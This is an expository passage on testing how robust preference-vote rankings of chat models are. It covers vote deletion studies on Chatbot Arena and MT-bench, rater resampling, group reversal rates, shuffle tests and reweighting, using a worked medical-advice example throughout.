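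The method is a form of the bootstrap, which usually resamples single comparisons instead of people. The usual version treats all 30,000 comparisons as independent, which makes the result look too certain. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that the confidence intervals on Arena, the public leaderboard for chat models, also assume independence, although the same person may judge several prompts. A developer can resample by rater only if the data link each vote to an anonymous rater identifier.

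In resamples of the fifteen raters in the medical example, the answer with a warning (B) and the plain answer (A) each beat both alternatives about 40% of the time. The referral to a doctor (C) does so about 5% of the time, and the remaining resamples contain a majority cycle. So if the developer recruited fifteen new people from a population divided exactly like these raters, A would be about as likely as B to beat both alternatives, even though B is the Condorcet winner in that population.

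### Finding the votes that decide the winner

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose deletion would change a leaderboard's top model, whereas resampling changes the pool at random. Trying every set would take far too long, so they adapted an approximation from statistics that estimates the effect of each vote separately.

They first fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. Let $x_n$ mark the two models compared in vote $n$, with 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. Let $y_n$ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let $p_n$ be its predicted chance of winning. Deleting the vote then changes the scores by about

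$$-(y_n-p_n)\,H^{-1}x_n$$

where the matrix $H$ measures how much information the votes contain about each score. Surprising votes matter most. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, deleting a loss to it moves the scores 19 times as far as deleting a win. Huang and colleagues use these estimates to choose the votes that do most to keep one model above another, starting with the models whose scores are closest. They then delete those votes, refit the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed.

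Any change they report is therefore real. But the method can miss some changes, because votes that have little effect individually may have a large effect together.

In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), deleting two votes (0.003%) changed the top model. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to models ranked far below it, on requests about packaging Python code and choosing C++ projects for a CV. Without them, it overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which of the two models led at first, but it must have been GPT-4-1106-preview, because deleting a model's losses can't lower its rank. They also showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which disagreed with the human rater each time. This is some evidence that the votes were unusual, but not that they were mistakes.

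Another of their experiments shows why two votes were enough. In each of 100 trials, they deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, and the leader changed in 23 of them. By a rough normal approximation, the lead was less than a tenth of a standard error. A new sample of the same size would have put the other model first almost half the time, so the two models could not be reliably ranked from these votes.

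Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which one model ranks below another only if its whole confidence interval lies below the other's. Under this rule, deleting 29 votes, or 0.05% of the same data, changed the group of models in first place. Huang and colleagues count any model joining or leaving that group as a change, which is a much smaller change than a new sole winner.

Rankings from MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, were more robust. Changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions explain the difference. But MT-bench compared only six models, some far apart in ability, while Chatbot Arena compared 64. Percentages of all votes also exaggerate the contrast, because most votes on Chatbot Arena did not involve the leaders. The average model there took part in about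 1,800 votes, and two votes are 0.1% of that. On MT-bench the average was about 1,100, and 92 votes are 8% of that. The gap is still large, but about a tenth of what the percentages of all votes suggest.

Replacing human raters with AI judges did not consistently make rankings more or less robust to lost votes. On Chatbot Arena, changing the top model required removing nine of 49,938 AI judgments, compared with two human votes, but changing the top three required removing fewer AI judgments than human votes. On MT-bench, rankings from AI judges were more fragile than those from human raters for every size of top group tested. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model should therefore not expect a sturdier ranking.

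### Deleting, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to reversed and added votes. They tested it on five sets of AI comparisons and two sets of sports results. The table gives the number of changes needed to change first place. The 2025 column shows Huang and colleagues' deletion counts.

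| Dataset | Votes or games | Deleted (2025) | Deleted (2026) | Reversed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human raters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

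The two studies' deletion counts differ in four of seven cases, most of all for WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by AI models. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set of deletions. Since both studies check their results by refitting the scores, the lower count is the better estimate of the minimum, unless they fitted different statistical models.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues conclude that targeted changes to less than 1% of the data can replace the top model. Their results support this by a wide margin on all but three datasets. Changing the top rank requires deleting more than 1% of the data on MT-bench, WebDev Arena and the tennis data, and reversing more than 1% on MT-bench and the tennis data.

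Reversing a vote usually affects the ranking more than deleting it, because it takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. Adding votes was less effective. Nine extra votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, but none of the tested additions, which went up to 5%, did so on MT-bench, Vision Arena or WebDev Arena.

They also ran a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the higher one with no overlap between their confidence intervals. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For example, at the boundary between ranks 22 and 23 on Chatbot Arena, the number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 19. These figures are pessimistic because the researchers chose the boundary in each dataset that looked easiest to cross.

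The ranking as a whole is much steadier than any single position in it. After the 30 most damaging reversals the method could find on Chatbot Arena, Kendall's tau with the original ranking was still about 0.985. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models had switched. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

Withdrawing a model disturbed the ranking far more. Removing the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, along with all its votes (6.2% of the data), changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. This can happen without manipulation, since companies routinely retire old models. The ranks shift because each model's Bradley–Terry score depends on the whole list of opponents.

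### Close scores and large samples

In a direct vote between two responses, the result reverses if the winner loses votes equal to its margin plus one. If the margin is $d$, as a share of $n$ raters, the result lies about $d\sqrt{n}$ standard errors from a tie. A larger sample therefore makes a given lead more certain, but losing essentially the same share of votes would reverse it. If 1.5 million raters preferred one response by a margin of 0.3%, the result would lie 3.7 standard errors from a tie, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a lead. Losing just over 0.3% of the raters, all from the winning side, would still reverse it.

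On leaderboards too, very few results decide which competitor comes first when the best ones are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues removed every Chatbot Arena vote that involved the second-placed model, which left the leader with a more distant rival. Changing the top model then took 38 deleted votes instead of 2, and it took 63 when they removed the second to fifth models together. Rankings of professional basketball teams gave similar results, so careless raters or vague prompts are unlikely to be the main cause of this sensitivity.

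Huang and colleagues recommend asking raters for more than a choice, such as how confident they are, and filtering out prompts that do little to separate models. They mention poetry and film recommendations as topics where comparing the best models may be less meaningful. Collecting more detail from raters would help in the medical example, where a slight preference for B counts as much as a strong one. Filtering prompts is riskier for a developer who wants to know what people value, because it could remove the prompts on which raters split evenly.

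### Whether a worst-case deletion matters

One could object that nobody loses votes in this way. The method uses the results to pick out the most decisive votes, whereas people drop out of surveys for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with the outcome. On this view, random deletion is the fairer test, and most leaderboards pass it easily. Deleting 1% of the votes at random left the top model in place in all 100 trials for every dataset that Huang and colleagues tested, except the human votes on Chatbot Arena.

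This objection is convincing for accidental losses, but some losses are systematic. As the earlier medical example showed, a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the majority can remove people from only one group. Raters may also choose which questions to answer, and those who think an assistant should leave medicine to doctors may be the most likely to skip a medical question. People can also manipulate votes deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred false votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena.

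A worst-case count is therefore most useful as a prompt for further checks. If removing two votes would change the winner, the developer should report a tie. If changing the winner would require removing a few per cent of the raters, the developer can look at who they are and whether recruitment or filtering could have excluded people like them. It makes sense to delete whole raters for this check, because losing a rater removes all of their votes, which tend to favour the same side.

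### Ranking models with fewer raters

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tests how rankings change when some raters are missing. It defines a method's stability as the average Kendall's tau between the method's ranking from all raters and its rankings from random subsets of raters of a fixed size. A score of 1 means the ranking never changes.

They argue that majority voting is unstable because of its sharp threshold. If a response gets four votes for "correct" and three for "incorrect", losing one rater from the majority leaves a tie, and losing two reverses the label. They state as a proposition that stability is always below 1 if even one label depends on a single vote. Their proof sketch also needs the models' overall scores to be close enough for a changed label to affect the order. Without this condition the claim fails, because changing one label does not affect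 the order when a model leads by fifty.

Their alternative estimates how each rater's answers relate to a response's true quality, for example whether the rater is strict or lenient. From this it works out the probability $\gamma_c$ that the response belongs to each quality level $c$, and gives it the expected credit

$$\sum_c \gamma_c\,v(c)$$

where $v(c)$ is 0 for an incorrect response, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 1 for a correct one. A response with a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being partly correct gets 0.8, while a single label would give it 1. The departure of one rater now shifts the credit a little instead of switching the label.

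The benefit was clearest on MT-bench, where 65 raters had judged 960 responses from six models. Each response had about seven judgments, and raters were unanimous on only 17% of responses. Bonagiri and colleagues converted the wins, ties and losses into the three quality levels and repeatedly drew subsets of the raters. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.259 places under majority voting and 0.197 under the new method. Close scores may again account for much of the movement in rank, since majority voting gave the top two models 0.791 and 0.781.

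On two other datasets, one of abusive conversations and one of factual errors in summaries, neither method's ranking changed. Each dataset compared only two systems, and their scores were far apart. On a small set of medical summaries, with 39 responses and two raters, rankings moved less under majority voting (0.503 places) than under the new method (0.587). In simulations with three to nine ratings per item, stability was 0.985–0.988 for majority voting and 0.989–0.992 for the new method. These differences are small, and the stability analysis used only ten repetitions for each setting, so the evidence that majority voting makes rankings less stable is modest.

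The new method assumes that every response has a true quality, so, like other models of rater skill, it can treat sincere disagreement as poor work. Its results on questions of values could therefore become more stable because it ignores dissent. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model could obscure genuine minority views if someone applies it to unsuitable data. Stability alone is also a poor goal, since a rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly stable.

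Stability scores also depend on how many raters each subset contains. If 1,500 raters prefer B to A by 800–700, random subsets of 150 will favour B about 78% of the time, favour A about 17% of the time, and tie otherwise. Subsets of 750 will favour B more than 99% of the time. Half the pool is a convenient subset size because a random half's result varies around the full pool's result about as much as the full pool's result would vary around the population's.

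### The medical question with 1,500 raters

Suppose the developer recruits 100 times as many raters as in the medical example, and the rankings keep the same proportions. B now beats both A and C by 800–700, while A beats C by 1,000–500. B's 53.3% share against A has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so it is about 2.6 standard errors from a tie. B beats both alternatives in about 99% of resamples, compared with 40% for the original fifteen raters.

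The developer would have to lose 101 of B's supporters, or 6.7% of all the raters, for A to beat B. If the developer lost 101 raters at random, the chance that all of them preferred B would be less than one in $10^{27}$. But 300 of the raters who prefer B to A rank the behaviours C-B-A, so their first choice is for the assistant to refer the person to a doctor. If about a third of them skipped the question because neither A nor B was their first choice, A would win.

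The Borda result is less secure. A still wins under Borda, and so under a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all the votes, but its lead is only 1.7 standard errors and it comes first in about 96% of resamples. Losing 51 raters who rank the behaviours A-C-B would put B ahead. Developers therefore need to run these tests with the rule they will use to make the decision.

All these calculations measure sampling error, the difference between one random set of raters and another. They can't detect composition error, which occurs when the pool contains the wrong proportions of each kind of rater. A third of the 1,500 raters come from Group 1, so about a third of the raters in every resample do too. If the target population is people with the medical condition, 60% of whom belong to Group 1, B's true support against A is 48%. The pool's 53.3% is then 5.3 points too high, and recruiting more raters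 in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

For a vote share, the average squared error is the sum of the two kinds:

$$\text{(composition error)}^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding raters reduces only the second term. With fifteen raters, the usual 95% interval for B's support runs from 28% to 79%, which contains the correct 48% but is too wide to be useful. With 1,500 raters, it runs from 50.8% to 55.9% and excludes the correct value, so the larger sample makes the developer more confident in a false result. Only reweighting the groups or recruiting them in different proportions would correct the error.

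## Testing whether the result holds in other populations

To learn whether the answer with a warning (B) would also win in other populations, the developer has to change the mix of groups deliberately, which resampling does not do, and eventually ask other people. Most of these checks use existing votes, so it makes sense to run them before paying for new ones.

### Deciding what must stay the same

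A developer could require that the same response comes first in every population, which is the strictest requirement, or only that the same responses remain acceptable. If the votes will train a reward model, the trained assistant's behaviour, such as how often its medical answers contain a warning, may matter more than either.

Whether the medical example passes depends on this choice. B wins the pooled count, but under maximin each group on its own chooses the plain answer (A), so B fails the strict requirement. The acceptability of A and B is more robust than the top response. Suppose again that each rater accepts their top two behaviours. In Group 1, all five raters accept B, three accept A and two accept C, the referral to a doctor. In Group 2, seven of ten accept A, seven accept C and six accept B. A and B therefore have majority acceptance in both groups and in any mixture of them,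 while C has it only if Group 1 makes up less than two thirds of the population.

The developer should write down the requirement and a tolerance before looking at the groups. For instance, the share of medical answers with a warning might be allowed to differ by at most five percentage points between populations. A tolerance is needed because a large enough study will nearly always find some difference.

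### Counting within each group

The next step is to count the votes within each group and see where the majorities oppose each other. Khalaf and colleagues summarise this for any two responses with a preference-reversal rate. They draw two groups at random, in proportion to how many votes each group cast on that pair, and calculate the probability that the groups have opposite majorities. If the groups that prefer the first response cast a share $p$ of the votes, and no group is tied, the rates they report equal

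$$2p(1-p)$$

The rate is highest, at 50%, when the groups on each side cast half the votes. In the medical example it is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 44%, for A against B and for B against C. It is zero for A against C, because both groups prefer A.

On the public leaderboard LMArena, with votes grouped by prompt language, the five most disputed pairs of models have rates of 42–47%. The table gives the number of votes behind each group's majority verdict.

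| Pair of models | Languages that prefer the first | Languages that prefer the second | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Opus 4 | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) | 44.3% |
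| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, Sonnet 3.7 | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) | 41.5% |

These rates are close to the maximum possible, so they are less moderate than they appear. The formal definition also requires two different groups, but the published figures include cases where the same group is drawn twice. If the two draws always produced different languages, the rate for the first pair would be 85%.

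But the evidence from the five pairs is thin. No language other than English has more than 30 votes on any of them, and they are the most extreme of 253 pairs among 23 models. If the speakers of all four languages were evenly split between two models, the English majority would still oppose the other three by chance one time in eight, ignoring ties. If 40 of the 253 pairs were that close, about five would show this pattern without any real difference between languages. Khalaf and colleagues may be right to conclude that preferences vary sharply across groups, but these five pairs cannot establish it.

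The reversal rate also does not reflect the size of each majority. In the medical example, it is 44% for both A against B and B against C, although the groups split 3–2 and 4–6 on the first pair and 5–0 and 3–7 on the second. Studies should therefore report the groups' margins and the number of raters with every reversal rate.

### Leaving out one group at a time

A reversal between groups matters for the decision only if it can change the winner. The developer can test this by leaving out one group at a time and repeating the whole analysis on the remaining raters. With only two groups, removing one leaves just the other, so B loses both times in the medical example.

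B's failure without Group 1 is no evidence that Group 1 is special, because removing a group also removes raters, and a close result might not hold after the removal of any five raters. If the developer removes five of the fifteen raters at random, B still beats both alternatives only 21% of the time.

The comparison becomes informative with 1,500 raters in the same proportions. When 500 raters are removed at random, B still beats both alternatives more than 99.9% of the time. When the 500 members of Group 1 are removed instead, B loses to C by 700–300. This loss must be due to Group 1's particular preferences, not just to having fewer raters.

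The same comparison is necessary when the groups differ greatly in size. English prompts are 71% of the LMArena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, so removing them would make the ranking much noisier regardless of what English speakers prefer.

The test also assumes that each rater belongs to one group. In HUMAINE, the ranking of chat models by Petrova and colleagues, a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could take part in three tournaments, one for each trait. Many comparisons probably count towards several strata. The 22 strata have at least 1,848 comparisons each, or more than 40,000 in total, but the 119,890 judgments, at five per comparison, come from only about 24,000 comparisons. Dropping the Democratic tournament would therefore leave many Democrats' votes in the data, so the developer has to remove the Democratic raters themselves.

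### How far the mix of groups must shift

Leaving out a group is an extreme change in composition. A group's share is more likely to drift than to fall to zero, so it helps to know the smallest shift that changes the winner. The radius $\rho$ from robust lotteries measures such shifts as the fraction of the total weight that moves between groups.

Suppose $y$ beats $z$ in the pool by an average margin $\bar m$. The quickest way to erase that lead is to take weight from the group that most favours $y$ and give it to the group that least favours it. Moving a share $\rho$ lowers the margin by $\rho$ times the difference between these two groups' margins, and Khalaf and colleagues prove that for small shifts nothing lowers it faster. The lead disappears at

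$$\rho^*=\frac{\bar m}{\max_g m_g-\min_g m_g}$$

provided the most favourable group has that much weight to give. Otherwise the developer continues with the next most favourable group.

B's margin over C is 0.067 in the pool, 1 in Group 1 and −0.4 in Group 2, so B loses its lead over C when Group 1's share falls by 0.067/1.4, or 0.048. B's lead over A would survive a shift of up to 0.167, because the groups' margins on that pair differ by only 0.4. The distance at which B stops being the Condorcet winner is therefore 0.048. Under maximin, B can still win despite a small loss to C, and it stops winning at 0.133, when Group 1's share has fallen from a third to a fifth.

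The developer can compare these distances with the shifts needed to match real populations. With the shares assumed earlier for Group 1 (30% of users, 15% of citizens and 60% of people with the condition), the mix must shift by 0.033, 0.183 and 0.267 respectively. Only the shift to users is small enough to leave B as the Condorcet winner. For a service already in use, past changes in the mix are a good guide to future ones. Khalaf and colleagues plot the languages of LMArena's prompts week by week, and a developer could check whether any week lies further from the average than the shift that changes the winner.

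Crossing the threshold can change the outcome abruptly. In an example from the same paper, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80–20. Spanish speakers' majority preferences form a cycle, with 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1, also by 80–20 each time. When English speakers make up 51% of the voters, the maximal lottery always chooses model 1. At 49%, it chooses models 1 and 3 with just under 50% probability each.

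Removing a group moves exactly its share of the weight to the other groups, so that share also limits how much the removal can change the result. If no shift smaller than 0.2 can change the winner, removing a group with less than 0.2 of the weight cannot change the winner.

The calculation accounts for changes in the mix of groups but assumes that preferences within each group stay the same. That assumption can fail even when the groups are defined the same way in both populations. In HUMAINE, Magistral Medium ranked five places lower among British people aged 55 and over than among Americans of the same age, a difference that reweighting the American votes by age would not have predicted.

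### Comparing the real groups with random ones

Any division of raters produces groups that differ somewhat. To find out whether the real groups differ more than random groups would, the developer can keep each rater's votes together, shuffle the group labels among the raters, and measure the difference again. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

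With fifteen raters the calculation is exact. There are 3,003 ways to choose five of them. In 56 of these (1.9%), all five prefer B to C, as Group 1 does. In 43%, at least three of the five prefer A to B, as in Group 1. So the groups probably differ over B and C, but their opposite majorities over A and B could easily be chance. If the developer had no reason to expect a difference in a particular direction, differences at least as large in the other direction also count, and the figures rise to 2.6% and 61%.

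*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) presents a shuffle test for larger datasets. It divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The paper's measures of agreement correct for chance, but simple percentages also work. When raters compare B with C, two members of Group 1 always agree, while a member and an outsider agree 30% of the time, so the ratio is 3.3.

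In the choice between A and B, however, two members of Group 1 agree 40% of the time, while a member and an outsider agree 48% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 0.83, even though the groups have opposite majorities. The ratio measures how united a group is, so a developer who wants to know what the group would choose still has to count its votes.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the test to 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The same 104 American raters judged every conversation. No result for a group defined by age, gender or race alone remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without correction, four of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level. They calculated each p-value from only the tail on the side where the observed value fell, so chance alone would make about 10% of the results, or three, significant.

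Combining race and gender gave a clearer result. White men agreed with each other 1.26 times as much as with other raters, and this remained significant after correction, while the ratio for White women was 0.75. These patterns largely cancel out when the developer looks at White raters as a whole. The pool contained only nine White men, and although the shuffle test accounts for the group's small size, a developer should still want to see the result repeated with other White men before planning recruitment around it.

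In their second dataset, 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged the offensiveness of 4,554 social media posts. Several regions did pass the corrected test, with ratios of 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. This supports testing a result in more than one region. Raters aged 18 to 30 passed the same test with a ratio of only 1.07, which shows that the size of a difference matters as well as its p-value.

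A different shuffle can reveal uneven exposure, the cause of Simpson's paradox. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes an example from Stack Exchange. Across all sessions, answers were more likely to be accepted the later they came in a writer's session, but among sessions of equal length, later answers were less likely to be accepted. People with long sessions wrote better answers throughout, and only they supplied the late ones. Lerman shuffled the gaps between answers, which changed how the answers were grouped into sessions. The overall rise remained, but the trends within sessions of equal length largely disappeared. If a pattern survives shuffling in the combined data but not within groups, the mix of people may have produced it.

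The developer can adapt this test to the earlier comparison, in which new users mostly saw response Y and long-time users mostly saw X, each against the current response Z. Shuffling the votes between X and Y within each kind of user removes any real difference between the two responses. New users would then prefer either one to Z 82% of the time, and long-time users 38% of the time. Y would still win about 73 of its 100 comparisons, and X only about 47. Uneven exposure alone would therefore produce a lead like the one Y has in the real data, 70 to 50.

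### Searching for groups and clustering the votes

The groups that matter may not be the ones the developer thought of, but testing many ways of grouping raters produces false alarms. If the developer tests 20 unrelated divisions at the 5% level and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results. It is meant to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted results are false. The medical example has three contests, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.017 if the others are large. The difference over B and C has a p-value of 0.026 and fails. With fifteen raters, this difference remains a suspicion to be checked with more people.

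Correction only works if the developer counts every division tried, including the uninteresting ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues deliberately limited their search through combinations of traits for this reason, but some of their most striking numbers still need caution. They rank ways of dividing raters by the highest ratio found in any one group. This favours divisions into many small groups, because small groups produce more extreme ratios by chance. For example, the group of raters who identified as neither men nor women had a ratio of 2.17, but it contained only 41 of more than 4,000 raters. The text describes this ratio as significant after correction, while the table of results marks it as significant only before correction.

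Alipourfard and colleagues automated the search for Simpson's paradox. Their program records whether a trend in the combined data is significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. It then divides the data by each other variable in turn, gives each group's trend a sign in the same way, and reports a paradox if the average of the groups' signs disagrees with the overall sign. This is convenient for finding candidates, but a trend can lose significance just because each group is small. Alipourfard and colleagues acknowledge that groups can be too small to measure reliably. If a developer applied the program to B's 800–700 lead over A and divided the 1,500 raters at random into ten equal groups, it would report a paradox more than a quarter of the time.

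Clustering raters by their votes avoids the need for labels, but testing the resulting groups on the same votes is circular. If a program sorts the fifteen raters by whether they prefer B to C, the groups will vote 8–0 and 0–7 on that question. Only one of the 6,435 ways to split the raters into eight and seven separates them this completely, so the shuffle test returns a p-value of about 0.00016 for a difference that the sorting created.

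One remedy is to form the clusters from some questions and compare them on others. The two groups just described vote 3–5 and 4–3 on A against B. A random seven of these 15 raters would favour A at least as strongly as the second group 40% of the time, so the votes give little evidence that the clusters differ beyond the question that defined them. Another remedy is to shuffle the votes on each question separately among the raters. This preserves the total for each question but removes any tendency for the same people to vote together. If clustering the shuffled votes produces groups that look just as distinct, the original clusters are probably an artefact.

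A census gives the number of people over 55 but not the number who would fall into a cluster of opinion, even one that passes these tests. To work out the winner in another population, the developer therefore has to ask people there some of the same questions.

### Asking people in another population

The most direct test is to have new raters judge the same responses. This is easy to get wrong across languages, because a model's responses can change with the language. Zhang and colleagues found that chat models' answers leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models' answers in Hindi moved towards traditional and survival values. If a developer generates new responses in Hindi, a change in the winner could come from the responses instead of the raters. For their survey of five countries, Zhang and colleagues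 had professional translators translate a fixed set of responses.

The responses must also differ in ways people care about. If raters in two countries choose among four nearly identical answers, they may split in the same proportions, and the developer would mistake this for agreement. Using more models does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues got better training data by asking one model for diverse answers than by sampling 21 models in the ordinary way.

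Changing how raters are recruited is also useful. All the American and British participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues came through Prolific, so a preference common to both samples might be particular to people who take paid online studies. Recruiting through a second firm in the same country would test this directly. The developer needs such a check before attributing a difference between countries to the countries themselves.

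Chance alone can make a result seem to fail in a new population. Suppose the original 1,500 raters prefer B to A by 800–700 and 1,500 new ones split 750–750. The first result is 2.6 standard errors from a tie and the second is exactly a tie, but they differ by only 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8, which chance could explain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, a developer needs almost 1,600 raters in each population.

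When the results differ, reweighting can show whether the cause is a different mix of groups or different preferences within them. For example, suppose the new population gives B 48% against A, and 60% of its members belong to Group 1. The developer reweights the new votes so that Group 1 has its original share of one third. If B's support rises to 53.3%, the mix of groups explains the whole difference, and the existing votes could have predicted the result. If it stays near 48%, people with the same group label have different preferences in the two populations, and the developer needs separate estimates for each.

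### Training the model again

A developer who cares about the trained assistant should train one model on each population's votes, as Ali and colleagues did with demographic groups, and give both models the same new prompts. Comparing the votes is not enough, because training can magnify a small difference in scores or miss a preference that the votes contain.

Two training runs on the same data also produce somewhat different models, so each population needs several runs. A difference between populations is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the difference between runs for the same population. A finding of no difference needs checking too, because two populations with opposite values could produce the same assistant if the compared responses were too similar for training to pick up either set of values.

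The test also requires classifying the assistants' answers, which Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. On responses with known labels, it was right 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the kind of value. That is accurate enough to detect large shifts, but lower accuracy in one language can create or hide a gap of several points, so raters from each population should check a sample of the classifications.

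A developer can also train a reward model without one group's votes, then count how many of that group's comparisons it predicts correctly. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to Group 2 ranks the behaviours A, C, B. It predicts six of Group 1's fifteen comparisons correctly, or 40%, which is worse than guessing. A model fitted to all the raters ranks the behaviours A, B, C and predicts eleven correctly, or 73%. The second model has an advantage, since its training data included Group 1's votes. A fair test would use members of Group 1 whose votes neither model was trained on, and training sets of equal size.

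To find out whether a reward model predicts what older people prefer, a developer needs comparisons that older people made. Tests of how a model treats a group do not show whether it predicts that group's preferences. For example, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines seven public reward models, and its materials include BBQ, a collection of questions about people of different ages, religions, races and other groups. Such questions can expose stereotypes about older people.

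### What each result justifies

The developer can adopt a response for everyone if it ranks first in every group large enough to measure, if it would still rank first under any plausible change in the mix of groups, and if new raters from other populations also choose it. Few contested questions will have a response that meets this standard, but meeting it is possible where most people agree. A developer should not treat every small difference between groups as a reason to doubt the result.

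If the developer understands how the winner changes with the mix of groups, they can reasonably adopt a response for a stated population. With 1,500 raters, B could be chosen as long as Group 1 makes up between 29% and 50% of users. The claim should include that range so that the developer knows when to repeat the vote.

If populations differ on the top response but find the same few acceptable, the assistant can offer more than one of them. In the medical example, it could ask whether the person wants a plain answer or one with a warning. This works for choices that mainly affect the person making them, but not for a public statement or a safety rule, where a single behaviour has to apply to everyone.

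If populations still disagree after adequate testing, more votes will not settle the matter. Someone has to choose a rule, such as one vote per person, one vote per country or a veto for the people most affected, and defend that choice openly. They should choose it before anyone knows which response each rule would select. If the samples are too small to tell the populations apart, the developer should treat the result as a tie and collect more votes before choosing a rule.

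### What to record

All these tests depend on information that is easy to record when people vote but often impossible to recover later. Without data on LMArena's voters, for example, Khalaf and colleagues had to put a Polish speaker who writes in English in the English group.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| An anonymous identifier for each rater | Shuffling, removing and clustering whole people instead of single votes |
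| Group information, with an option not to answer | Counts within groups, and reweighting to another population |
| Every response each rater saw, and how the system chose it | Detecting uneven exposure |
| Ties, skipped questions and votes removed by filters | Checking whether some groups dropped out more than others |
| Country, language, date and recruiting firm | Separating a difference between populations from a difference between samples |
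| The main division, counting rule and tolerance, fixed before the vote | Distinguishing a planned test from a search |
| Every other division tried | Correcting for the number of tests |

It is especially important to check which comparisons each group saw when a system chooses them as it goes. HUMAINE, by Petrova and colleagues, ran a separate tournament for each stratum and picked the pairs whose outcome was least certain, so a model could face different opponents in different groups. HUMAINE also let people return for later rounds and removed fewer than 1.6% of participants after repeated warnings about low effort. An analyst who has the participant identifiers, the pairs shown and a record of removals can check whether any of this affected a group's result.

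Group information also creates a privacy risk, because a rare combination of traits can identify someone. Prabhakaran and colleagues used data from raters who described themselves and could skip any demographic question. They suggest first running a pilot in which a varied pool of raters judges the same items, then recruiting by the traits that turn out to matter. A developer can then stop asking about traits that made no difference, but should choose the groups using only the pilot data, then test them on votes from new raters.
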